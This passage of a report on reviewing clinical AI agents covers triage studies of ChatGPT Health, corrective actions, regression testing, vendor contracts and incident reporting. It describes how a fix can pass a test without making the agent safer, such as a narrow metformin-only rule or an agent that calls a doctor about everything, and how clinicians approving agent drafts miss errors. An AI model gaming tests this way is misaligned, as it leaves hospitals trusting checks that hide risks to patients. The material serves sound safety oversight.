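The study used 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. It tested each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. Each of the 960 prompts required one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

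Three physicians set the correct level of urgency using clinical guidelines. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table covers the other half, which had a single correct level. Under-triage is advice that is less urgent than the correct level, and over-triage is advice that is more urgent.

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
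|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | Not possible | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% | 52% | Not possible |

The 52% comes from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables show that the chatbot under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in five of 32. In an extra test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), it did not under-triage in any of 128 responses. Across all six scenarios, the under-triage rate is 17%. Neither figure is a general estimate of how often the chatbot misses emergencies, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose.

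The asthma responses are still worth a reviewer's attention. In one, the agent described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then played it down because he could still speak in full sentences. Including laboratory results and other findings cut over-triage of patients who could stay at home from 95% to 34%, but did not appear to help with emergencies. Under-triage of emergencies was 56% with the findings and 47% without them, a difference that chance could explain.

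Comments from friends or relatives made the advice less stable. Some were falsely reassuring, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, and others were falsely alarming. In vignettes with two acceptable levels, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with a comment and 3.3% without one. The paper's summary reports that most shifts were towards less urgent care, but the majority was narrow (21 of 40). Of the 32 shifts that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. In the more urgent vignettes with one correct answer, under-triage was slightly lower with a comment than without (13.4% compared with 17.9%), but this difference could again be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't show that reassurance from a friend or relative made the chatbot miss emergencies.

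ChatGPT Health also escalates automatically by showing a banner that directs users to a suicide crisis line. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when a patient described thoughts of taking pills, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same story. It never appeared for ten of the 14 vignettes, which covered seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts in two versions each. In the pills case, irrelevant information caused a missed escalation, and a hospital could look for the same fault by adding harmless details to its own agent's test cases.

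### Criticism of the test

In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer pointed out that the emergencies covered only two conditions and that most of the failures involved asthma. The same reviewer argued that the count of 960 responses overstated the size of the test, because changing race, sex and other details had little effect on the answers. Another reviewer doubted that the prompts resembled what real users write.

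The researchers replied that standardised prompts let them isolate the effect of each detail. They also argued that real users give less complete information, so the chatbot would probably do no better with them. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* gives some support for this. It describes a study in which a language model triaged accurately on its own but did far worse when people supplied the information. The people left things out or misread its answers, and the model sometimes focused on a single term. But a test that forbids the chatbot from asking questions removes its main way of filling in missing information.

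Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the required answer format mattered in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave six other models the original 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, comments and so on. They also rewrote the vignettes as a patient might write them and let the models answer freely. Two AI judges then converted each free answer into one of the four levels. The table gives under-triage rates for the four emergency vignettes.

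| Wording of the case | Models had to choose a level | Models answered freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | 21% | 50% |

In the rewritten version, all of the under-triaged free answers advised same-day care, which the judges scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check his glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or he couldn't measure them. About 60% of all free answers to the rewritten cases made the next step depend on information the model didn't have.

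This shows that how conditional advice is scored can greatly change the result. It doesn't show that the advice was safe, because each format produced new answers and the models may have recommended different things. Fraile Navarro and colleagues accept this. In an earlier version of their paper, they blamed the format rather than the models' ability, but they have since narrowed the claim. They also didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which had under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in their unvaried versions.

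OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study didn't reflect typical use and that it continually updates the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to Fraile Navarro and colleagues. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since announced a dedicated space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records, so the January results come from an earlier version of the product.

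The asthma result is the hardest to attribute to format, because without test results, most answers from the six models placed that patient below the emergency level in every format. But the dispute over this case is partly between clinicians, since the physician who checked a sample of the answers didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for a patient who could speak in full sentences.

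Requiring a single answer may suit an agent, even if it seems artificial for a chatbot. An agent that sorts messages has to put each one in a queue, and one that renews prescriptions has to send the order or stop. Neither can choose a conditional action such as "today, unless the ketones are high". A hospital should therefore test an agent by the action it takes. If the agent gives a patient conditional advice, reviewers should ask whether she had a ketone meter and whether the agent checked back with her.

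### Measurements in real care

Most field evidence comes from tools that advise patients where to seek care, rather than from agents. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% (nine of 581 assessments) to 17.2% (151 of 877). Over-triage ranged from 8% to 29%. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the AI.

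Differences in how studies define under-triage may explain part of this range. The study with the 2% rate used a stricter definition based on potential harm. In another, clinicians judged that the tool had under-triaged 14 of 126 assessments, but none of those patients had life-threatening symptoms. A hospital that compares its agent with a published rate needs to check that it is counting the same cases as the study.

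One of the older studies, which dates from the surge in COVID-19 cases, didn't report under-triage. It found that 53% of the patients the tool classed as emergencies didn't visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have ignored sound advice and others may have recovered, so this figure doesn't measure how often the tool was wrong.

Reiter describes a more recent trial of a Google chatbot in which the supervising physicians stopped none of the 100 sessions. The true rate of sessions that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The trial also measured when the supervisors stepped in, not whether the chatbot would have called them itself.

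There is less evidence about agents that telephone patients. El Arab and colleagues mention automated calls before medical procedures, which nurses reviewed and attested. A nurse who reviews the calls may catch a missed escalation before it matters, so good results with that arrangement wouldn't show that an agent could make follow-up calls alone. El Arab and colleagues recommend studying the whole pathway, including escalation.

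Utah's early results for Doctronic allow a rough estimate of an agent's sensitivity in real use. If the agent escalated the 28% of requests that it didn't recommend for renewal, then with the physicians' agreement rates of 91% for renewals and 69% for escalations, every 1,000 requests would include about 193 appropriate escalations, 87 overcautious ones and 65 renewals that physicians didn't approve. If each of those 65 counts as a missed escalation, the agent's sensitivity was about 75%. With the 97% agreement that the company later claimed, it would be about 90%.

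Both estimates are probably too favourable, because physicians who reviewed renewals without laboratory results would have counted a case like the metformin one as a success.

### Judging a call without relying on the outcome

A call can be right even if the patient turns out to be well. If the agent is meant to call when the risk reaches 2%, most borderline calls will be about patients who have nothing wrong, and a panel that marks all of these calls as errors will make the agent less likely to call. The agent can also fail to call when it should have without the patient coming to harm. Because of hindsight bias, reviewers need a way to judge the decision before they learn how the patient fared.

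The panel should write its criteria before anyone reads the case. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of answers to questions about breathing problems, offers usable rules. Its reviewers scored the clearest recommendation that applied to the symptoms the patient had described, and ignored advice that depended on other symptoms. They had a separate category for answers that recommended no time or place for care. They also distinguished ordinary from severe under-triage, and recorded major safety errors such as false reassurance separately.

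A hospital could adapt these rules for an agent by applying them to the action it took instead of to a recommendation. For each case, reviewers would record whom the agent called, how urgently, and with what information. They should also note any conditional advice, because a score alone would omit it.

The criteria also need separate limits for over-triage and under-triage. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* tested a system against limits that the researchers had set in advance. The system met the limit for over-triage but failed those for under-triage. A single accuracy target could have hidden the under-triage failure, which is the more dangerous of the two.

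Reviewers should assess what the agent did separately from what it should have done. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to recheck 15 disputed answers, the physician's reading of the advice matched at least one AI judge's every time. But the physician's view of the right level fell within the original study's accepted range in only six cases. Most of the apparent disagreement about the models was therefore disagreement about the standard. The sample deliberately included difficult cases, so the usual rate of disagreement is probably lower.

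The three physicians in the ChatGPT Health study agreed almost perfectly (0.90, where 1 is complete agreement). They worked from shared guidelines that one of them had compiled, which may have helped them agree. At least one clinician who did not help write the hospital's criteria should judge some of the cases. Where competent clinicians disagree, the panel can accept a range of actions.

However, accepting a range of answers can hide a consistent tendency toward one of them. When both the emergency department and a visit within 24 to 48 hours were acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time. Each answer was defensible, so a panel that reviewed them one by one would have found no fault. Reviewers would have to count the choices across cases to notice the pattern.

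The blinded files described earlier, which stop just before the agent acted, also work here if they mix cases that it escalated with cases that it didn't. Clinicians then decide, without seeing the agent's choice, what they would have done. *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, a 2024 evaluation, recruited 2,543 real patients and used three panels, one of which studied redacted discharge notes. A hospital could likewise keep discharge notes for a second panel, because they help to establish what was wrong with the patient but also contain much that the agent could not have known.

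Reviewing long conversations takes one more step, because the right action can change as the patient gives more information. In an invented case, an agent phones a woman five days after a knee operation. She mentions a sore calf, which could be ordinary pain after surgery. Two answers later she adds that the whole leg is swollen. Near the end of the call she says she is short of breath, but the agent records the call as routine.

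A reviewer who reads the whole transcript at once may suspect a blood clot from the first sentence. If a colleague instead reveals the patient's answers one at a time, the reviewer can record after each one whether the criteria required a human, and how soon. The swelling might justify a call to a clinician that day, and the breathlessness might justify an ambulance. The panel would then know that the agent missed two chances to escalate, and that the second was far more urgent.

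The reviewer should also write down what the agent ought to have asked. If the woman had never mentioned her breathing because nobody asked, a reviewer who considered only what the agent knew would excuse the routine entry, even though a competent nurse who heard about a swollen leg after surgery would have asked about her breathing.

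## What a review should change and who must be told

Suppose the panel in the metformin case has found that the agent had no laboratory results, that its summary left out kidney function, and that the nurse had one minute for a check that takes two. The easiest response is an email reminding nurses to check kidney function before they approve a renewal, but it would probably change little. The panel also has to decide whom to tell, because other clinics may use the same agent with the same gap.

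### Matching changes to findings

Each change should answer a particular finding. The table gives invented examples for a renewal agent.

| Finding | Type of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent couldn't read kidney results | Tools | Connect the laboratory system |
| The agent had the result but misread it | Instructions | Rewrite the instructions and test the agent again |
| The agent called nobody about a missing result | Escalation threshold | Call a clinician if there is no recent result |
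| Nothing blocked the unsafe order | Fixed safety check | Have ordinary software stop the order |
| The summary left out kidney function | Screen design | Display "kidney function: not available" |
| The nurse had too little time, or didn't know that software wrote the summary | Staffing and training | Give her fewer approvals per hour, and explain what the agent can't see |
| Nobody noticed until the patient fell ill | Monitoring | Search each week for renewals without a recent result |
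| The agent handled drugs it couldn't check | Permitted actions | Remove those drugs from its list |
| Nobody can explain what the agent did | Suspension | Switch it off until someone can |

For each of their five constructed cases, Mui and colleagues propose a check that ordinary software could make. For a child with an ear infection, the software would calculate the antibiotic dose from the child's weight and confirm it was within a safe range. For a woman with a previous blood clot, it would look for that history before anyone refilled a contraceptive containing oestrogen. They do not propose retraining the model for any of the five. This is sensible, because a hospital can often add a check itself but usually depends on a vendor to change the model.

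The panel should test its explanation before it chooses a change. Mui and colleagues describe a triage case in which a bystander's reassurance leads a model to underestimate the urgency, and they propose testing models against such comments. They cite the ChatGPT Health study, but its results don't show that reassurance made the chatbot miss emergencies. A hospital that assumed reassurance was the cause might fix the wrong fault. Replaying its own case with and without the comment would help it find out whether the comment changed the model's assessment.

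Some changes can't wait for the full review. The clinic could take metformin and every other drug that requires a blood test off the agent's list on the day it discovers the missing connection. It would need to suspend the whole agent only if it couldn't tell which patients were at risk.

### Why reminders rank low

The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015) ranks corrective actions by how much they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) developed the ranking in 2001 from a scheme for protecting workers in other industries. The last column of the table extends the ranking to clinical agents, which *RCA2* doesn't cover.

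| Strength | Examples from *RCA2* | Possible equivalents for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Connectors that fit only the correct tube; a simpler process; standard equipment | Software that can't send a metformin order without a recent kidney result |
| Intermediate | Two nurses calculating a dose independently; a lower workload; a checklist | A nurse who makes her own decision before she sees the agent's |
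| Weaker | One person reviewing another's calculation; warnings; new policies; training | A nurse who approves the agent's draft; a reminder to check |

A reminder ranks low because it leaves the cause in place. The nurse still has one minute for a two-minute check, and she is most likely to forget the reminder when she is busiest. The National Patient Safety Foundation points out that retraining one person may prevent her from repeating a mistake but does not stop colleagues in the same situation from making it. The effect of wider training fades as staff leave and are replaced.

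The ranking also distinguishes between two kinds of human check that hospitals can easily confuse. Having two nurses each calculate a dose is an intermediate safeguard, because the second doesn't start from the first one's answer. Having a nurse review a finished calculation is a weaker one. Most human oversight of agents is the weaker kind, since the clinician sees the agent's proposal and approves it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), a *BMJ* article, argues that this arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and can't be relied on to protect patients. Physicians in the message simulation missed about two-thirds of the planted errors, which supports the second claim.

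Writing "always check kidney function" into the agent's instructions has some of the weakness of a reminder, although it looks like an engineering fix. A language model may not follow an instruction every time, whereas a fixed check outside the model blocks the order whatever the model produces.

Weaker actions are still useful. The clinic could send the reminder as a stopgap while engineers connect the laboratory system, and nurses need to know what information the agent can't access. The National Patient Safety Foundation accepts weaker actions as temporary measures but wants every review to produce at least one intermediate or stronger action.

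A panel can't use the ranking to judge whether an action addresses the right cause. A fixed check on kidney results would rank as strong but would be useless if the fault was that the agent opened the wrong patient's record. Some of the categories are also debatable. The ranking lists "tangible involvement by leadership" among the stronger actions, although such involvement depends on people as much as training does.

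### How often reviews produce strong actions

Investigations rarely recommend strong actions. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 investigations of the most serious incidents at 56 Australian health services. It classified 6% of the recommendations as strong, 51% as medium and 43% as weak. Only a fifth of the investigations produced a strong recommendation. A typical weak recommendation asked staff to ensure that "learnings are shared with the relevant department".

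One of their examples of a strong recommendation altered an electronic form so that only a doctor of a certain seniority could authorise changes to the criteria for calling an emergency team. A hospital could protect its agent's escalation thresholds in the same way.

Other research has reached similar results. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of studies of local investigations, found that less than 7% of recommendations might count as strong. According to *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports*, most proposals in medication error reports were weak or vague, or lacked a specific action. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* cites research by Kellogg and colleagues in which root cause analyses most often led to training and the reinforcement of existing policies.

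National investigators don't seem to do better. In *From safety science to operational reality*, Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026) classified 39 recommendations from the predecessor of HSSIB, England's national investigations body, and rated 36 as weak, three as intermediate and none as strong. The comparison is a little unfair, because national bodies often have to work through policy and leave hospitals to devise the stronger local measures. But Peerally and colleagues' interviews suggest that those local measures can't be relied on to follow.

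Part of the explanation is that investigators look mainly at people. In the Australian investigations, 47% of the contributing factors concerned the people involved, and a panel that finds a nurse was careless is likely to recommend training. Cost is another factor. Bierbaum, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, interviewed 110 people, mostly Australian health service staff who take part in reviews. Some described a learned powerlessness, in which teams stop proposing expensive changes to the system and settle for weaker ones that need fewer resources.

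It is much less certain that root cause analyses prevent recurrence. *Prioritising recommendations following analyses of adverse events in healthcare* argues that the recurrence of similar events is a better measure of learning than the total number of events, which can rise because staff report more. It notes that surgeons in the United States still operated on the wrong site about 1,300 to 2,700 times a year, despite earlier analyses of such events. These figures are discouraging, but they don't show how many cases there would have been without those analyses.

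The most favourable evidence for root cause analyses comes from a 2013 study of VA facilities. PSNet reports that facilities that performed fewer than four analyses had higher rates of adverse events than those that performed more. The analyses may have helped, or well-run hospitals may both investigate more and harm fewer patients. Bowditch and colleagues conclude that little evidence links investigations to reductions in harm.

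Staff are more optimistic. In the survey by Bierbaum and colleagues, 68% agreed that actions taken after investigations prevent similar incidents, though only 45% thought recommendations were achievable. Most participants who gave job details worked in quality and safety, so they had reason to believe in the process.

None of these studies concerned AI agents. An agent may have an advantage over a nurse, who may forget her training, because a correction to software applies to every later case until someone changes the software again.

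### Turning a case into a permanent test

A hospital can protect a correction by turning the case into a test that every new version of the agent must pass. For the metformin case, it would first remove the woman's name, address and record number, and any identifying details in the free text. It should move all the dates by the same number of days, so that the blood test still comes a month before the renewal. It has to keep her kidney result, because the test depends on it. An unusual combination of details could still identify a patient, so the hospital needs to store the file securely.

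Next, clinicians list the acceptable actions. The agent may call a doctor or ask for a recent result, but it must not send the renewal, regardless of what it writes about kidney disease.

A single version of the case is too easy to pass, so the hospital should vary the details:

| Variation | Acceptable action |
|---|---|
| Poor kidney result | Call a doctor |
| No result | Ask for one or call a doctor |
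| Normal result, one month old | Renew |
| Normal result, three years old | Ask for a new one or call a doctor |
| Poor result, and the patient says her blood test was fine | Call a doctor |
| Poor result, with a different drug that the kidneys clear | Call a doctor |
| Normal result, with an irrelevant remark about a relative's kidney disease | Renew |

The hospital should run these tests in a copy of the system that can't reach real pharmacies. It should repeat them before any change to the model, the instructions, the tools or the drug list. A monthly run would also help catch changes the vendor didn't announce.

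Each variation needs several runs, for the same reason that replays do. Suppose the hospital runs 12 variations 25 times each and rejects any version that fails once. An agent that makes a mistake in 0.5% of runs would fail the test 78% of the time (1 − 0.995^300). Rejecting that version is right if a 0.5% error rate is too high for the drug. But if no version passes reliably, the hospital needs a fixed check outside the model.

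### Fixes that create new problems

A vendor can make an agent pass a test without making it safer. The easiest way is to add the instruction "never renew metformin without a kidney result". The agent will then handle metformin correctly but may still make the same mistake with lithium, which also requires blood tests. Many successful runs of one case are evidence about that case only. The hospital can guard against such narrow fixes by keeping some test variations secret from the vendor and testing the agent on other drugs where it could make the same mistake.

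An agent can also pass easily by calling a doctor about everything. The versions of the case with normal results are meant to detect this, but even a reasonable new rule can produce too many calls. Suppose the clinic renews 1,000 metformin prescriptions a month and tells the agent to call a doctor whenever it has no recent kidney result. Until somebody connects the laboratory system, the agent will never have a result, so it will call 1,000 times a month. At five minutes each, the calls would take about 83 hours.

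If the clinic connects the laboratory system first, the agent might find recent results for 900 patients, 20 of them poor. It would then call about those 20 and the 100 patients without a recent result, which would take ten hours. The panel should estimate the number of calls before it approves a rule. It can do this quickly by applying the rule to last month's renewals and counting the calls.

### Checking that a change worked

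The National Patient Safety Foundation wants each action to have a measure, an expected result, a date for checking it and one person responsible for the check. A process measure shows whether people carried out the action, and an outcome measure shows whether it helped. In the foundation's example, a hospital introduces new technology to encourage the use of hand gel. The hospital has observers watch 100 encounters between staff and patients over seven days and expects 95% compliance. It also looks for a 20% fall in infections spread by staff, which takes longer to measure.

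For the metformin case, the process measure could be the share of renewals in which the agent retrieved a recent kidney result. Serious harm matters most, but it is too rare to be a useful measure at first. Suppose the old agent harmed one patient in every 2,000 renewals. A clinic with 1,000 renewals a month would expect one case every two months. It would need six months without a case before luck became an unlikely explanation, because the old agent would have about a 5% chance of harming no one in that time.

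Unsafe renewals are easier to count. If 2% of renewals were unsafe before the change and the change had no effect, the clinic would expect five unsafe renewals among its next 250. It would find none less than 1% of the time, so the clinic could see an improvement within about a week. Somebody has to compare the renewals with the laboratory's records, because the agent's trace would show no error if the new connection returned the wrong patient's results.

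Joyce and colleagues also want hospitals to confirm that a safeguard doesn't disrupt care. The clinic should therefore track the extra calls, the time doctors take to answer them, and the number of patients who run out of tablets while they wait. It should repeat these measurements after a few months and after each update. The National Patient Safety Foundation recommends independent audits to confirm that changes last, since staff may bypass a safeguard that blocks too many good prescriptions.

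### Who can order changes

A review's recommendations achieve nothing unless someone is required to act on them. Mui and colleagues want a review panel to be independent, report to the safety committee, have the power to assign and track changes, and have a defined threshold for notifying senior leaders, vendors, regulators or other outside authorities about an event.

England's experience suggests that reviewers need the power to assign actions as well as independence. HSSIB is independent of the organisations it investigates but can't force them to act. In focus groups with Peerally and colleagues, its investigators said they had softened recommendations that recipients called unachievable and had struggled to find the right person in large national bodies. Recipients complained that investigators had not worked out the costs, with one saying, "You haven't demonstrated the business case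 for it." The study covered only 12 investigators and 11 recipients, but a hospital panel could easily run into the same problems.

The panel can avoid some of them by estimating the cost of each change and naming one person with the authority and budget to make it. The National Patient Safety Foundation warns against giving the job to a committee, because shared responsibility makes action less likely. It wants the chief executive or another top manager to approve or reject each action. If the manager rejects one, the hospital should record the reason and the team should find an alternative. In the metformin case, a manager who refuses to pay for the laboratory connection would then have to accept the remaining risk in writing.

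The notification threshold should not depend on the patient's outcome alone. A hospital could require staff to tell its leaders and the vendor on the same day if any of the following is true:

- a patient died or suffered serious harm, and the agent may have contributed by acting or by failing to act
- the same fault may be affecting other patients
- the agent did something outside its permitted actions
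- nobody can establish what the agent did

The missing laboratory connection would meet the second condition even if a pharmacist had stopped the prescription. The hospital shouldn't wait for the review to end before notifying anyone. The National Patient Safety Foundation allows up to 72 hours to start a review and 30 to 45 days to finish it, and an agent could renew thousands of prescriptions in that time.

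### Vendor contracts

A panel can assign an action to a vendor only if the contract obliges the vendor to cooperate. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to choose vendors that will disclose known risks and limitations, and to ask for notice of updates, particularly when a vendor adds AI to an existing product. They also advise hospitals to agree with vendors on a process for reporting safety concerns and investigating them together.

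For an agent, a hospital should turn these expectations into specific terms. The contract could require the vendor to:

- keep full traces for an agreed period and stop any deletion on request
- send the trace of a reported case, including the inputs and the agent's configuration, within a few days
- keep earlier versions available for replays
- warn the hospital when another customer finds a fault that may affect it
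- let the hospital run its own tests before an update takes effect
- let the hospital suspend the agent without a financial penalty

The hospital should also refuse any confidentiality clause that would stop it from describing a fault to regulators or other hospitals. Small clinics may lack the bargaining power to get all of this. If a vendor won't provide traces, a clinic can still limit the agent to actions that staff can check and undo without the traces.

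### Legal protection for reviews

Staff may hesitate to speak openly if a lawyer could later quote them in court. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act protects certain material that hospitals prepare to improve safety. Mui and colleagues note that documents from an AI review may qualify for this protection if the hospital conducts the review within its "patient safety evaluation system", the formal arrangement for collecting and analysing such material.

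This protection doesn't cover original records. A lawyer can still seek the patient's chart, the order the agent sent and the pharmacy's dispensing record, even if reviewers have copied them into a protected file. The agent's trace probably counts as an original record too, because the software creates it whether or not anyone holds a review. In the metformin case, the panel's discussion of why the clinic launched without laboratory data might be protected, but the manager's email approving the launch would not be.

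The Act also does not allow a hospital to withhold a report that another law requires. A hospital should take legal advice before it sends the panel's analysis to a vendor. It can usually describe the fault and send the relevant part of the trace instead, with the patient's details removed.

### Where to report

The right channel depends on the country and on whether the law treats the agent as a medical device.

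| Channel | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Deaths and serious injuries to which a medical device may have contributed | Many administrative and documentation tools are not devices |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance, 2025 | Unsafe recommendations, failing performance and near misses | Voluntary guidance |
| Yellow Card scheme, United Kingdom | Suspected problems with medicines and medical devices, including software | Relies on somebody suspecting the product |
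| HSSIB, England | National investigations of safety problems | No power to enforce its recommendations |
| Victorian Department of Health guidance, 2026 | Roles and notification routes for AI in the Australian state's public health services | Applies only to those services |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | In most cases, harm must already have occurred |

American hospitals have ten working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. They must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. They may report a malfunction that harmed nobody, but they don't have to. If a pharmacist had caught the metformin renewal, the law would not have required the clinic to tell the FDA.

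According to Joyce and colleagues, broader guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (an industry group that writes standards) counts unsafe recommendations and near misses as patient safety events. A hospital that follows it would record the error the pharmacist caught and could share that record voluntarily.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. Older guides may still give the original dates, so a hospital should confirm whether its agent counts as high-risk and which date applies. The delay doesn't suspend the separate EU reporting rules already in place for medical devices.

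### A test of notification rules on ten incidents

Even where a reporting rule applies, it may miss the incidents it is meant to catch. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. It applies them to ten incidents to see whether they would have triggered a response and on what evidence, then changes some of the facts to see whether the answer changes. Five incidents called for international coordination, two for an alert, and three for no response.

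The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harm that builds up from many small events. For example, the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A rule applied to each image separately might have rated it as moderately serious, and the researchers reached the threshold for a response only by grouping the images.

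The example closest to health care was psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT. Gomez and colleagues call this a "standing condition" because there is no single event to report.

They found related weaknesses in existing laws. The EU AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, mostly require reporting only after harm has occurred. SB 53 also refers to "a single incident", and its thresholds include death or serious injury to more than 50 people. By contrast, EU rules require financial companies to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

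A hospital can miss a shared cause when it reviews near misses one at a time. Suppose pharmacists at five branches each catch one unsafe metformin renewal. The hospital would record five minor near misses if it judged each event separately, but grouping them by cause would show that the agent renews metformin without kidney results at all five branches.

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose that organisations measure a normal rate and respond when it changes. Suppose pharmacists usually return five of an agent's prescriptions a month, and the hospital investigates any month in which they return ten or more. Chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 3% of months. If a fault doubled the average to ten, the hospital would notice within two months about 79% of the time. This method would miss an agent that has always been unsafe, because the normal rate would already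 be unsafe. The hospital therefore also needs a limit based on what patients can tolerate.

Hospitals shouldn't copy the eight criteria unchanged. In one incident, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user's violent conversations, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. The criteria excluded this incident because the AI was a possible means of detecting the danger and had not caused it. A hospital with the same rule would exclude most missed escalations, since an agent that books a routine appointment for a man with chest pain doesn't cause his heart attack.

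The test was also small, and other assessors might have judged some incidents differently. The researchers used the ten incidents to test their own criteria, but based their criticisms of the EU and Californian laws mainly on reading the texts as they stood in April 2026. Their account of severity is hard to follow. They report that grouping raised the image and psychological cases above the threshold, but that neither case reached the required level in any single category of harm. Their objection to judging events one at a time is still sound without the scores, because no single near miss in the pharmacy example would reveal the shared cause.

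### Sharing lessons between hospitals

A single hospital or clinic may see too few cases to recognise a fault. Suppose an agent harms one patient per 10,000 renewals, and 40 clinics each use it for 2,500 renewals a year. Each clinic would see one case every four years on average, while all 40 together would see ten a year. The vendor could compare the traces from all 40 but might never learn that a patient had fallen ill. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers often see a hazard first and have the least incentive to report it.

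Joyce and colleagues recommend networks in which hospitals, developers and regulators share what they learn. One early example is the American College of Radiology's data registry, which automatically collects results from certain AI tools at participating organisations and sends each organisation an analysis of its own performance. Because the registry combines their data, it can detect a trend sooner than any of them could alone. Hospitals could also share parts of their AI inventories, such as which version of a tool they use and its known risks.

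Sharing lessons between organisations is still uncommon. In the survey by Bierbaum and colleagues, 57% of participants disagreed that lessons from other organisations reached them. PSNet lists failure to combine data across institutions as one reason root cause analyses achieve less than they should.

The extra work is a serious objection. Staff who conduct reviews already report heavy workloads, and the national organisations in Peerally and colleagues' study felt overwhelmed by recommendations. "We're drowning in it," one representative said. More reports would make this worse unless someone filtered them. Automatic collection would reduce the work, and a hospital could ask to receive only alerts about tools in its inventory.

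Secrecy is another obstacle, because vendors want to protect their products, hospitals fear bad publicity, and patients have a right to privacy. Hospitals could avoid some of these problems by sharing test cases instead of full reviews. A test case can describe a patient with failing kidneys and the action an agent should take without naming the hospital, the patient or the vendor. Other hospitals could run it on their own agents to check for the same fault, which would be more useful to them than a long report.

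Hospitals may also worry that a shared report will become evidence in a lawsuit. Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider "safe harbours", legal protections for organisations that share safety information. Overly broad protections could make it harder for injured patients to learn what happened or get compensation. A narrower rule could prevent lawyers from using the shared report but still let them obtain the patient's chart and the agent's trace.
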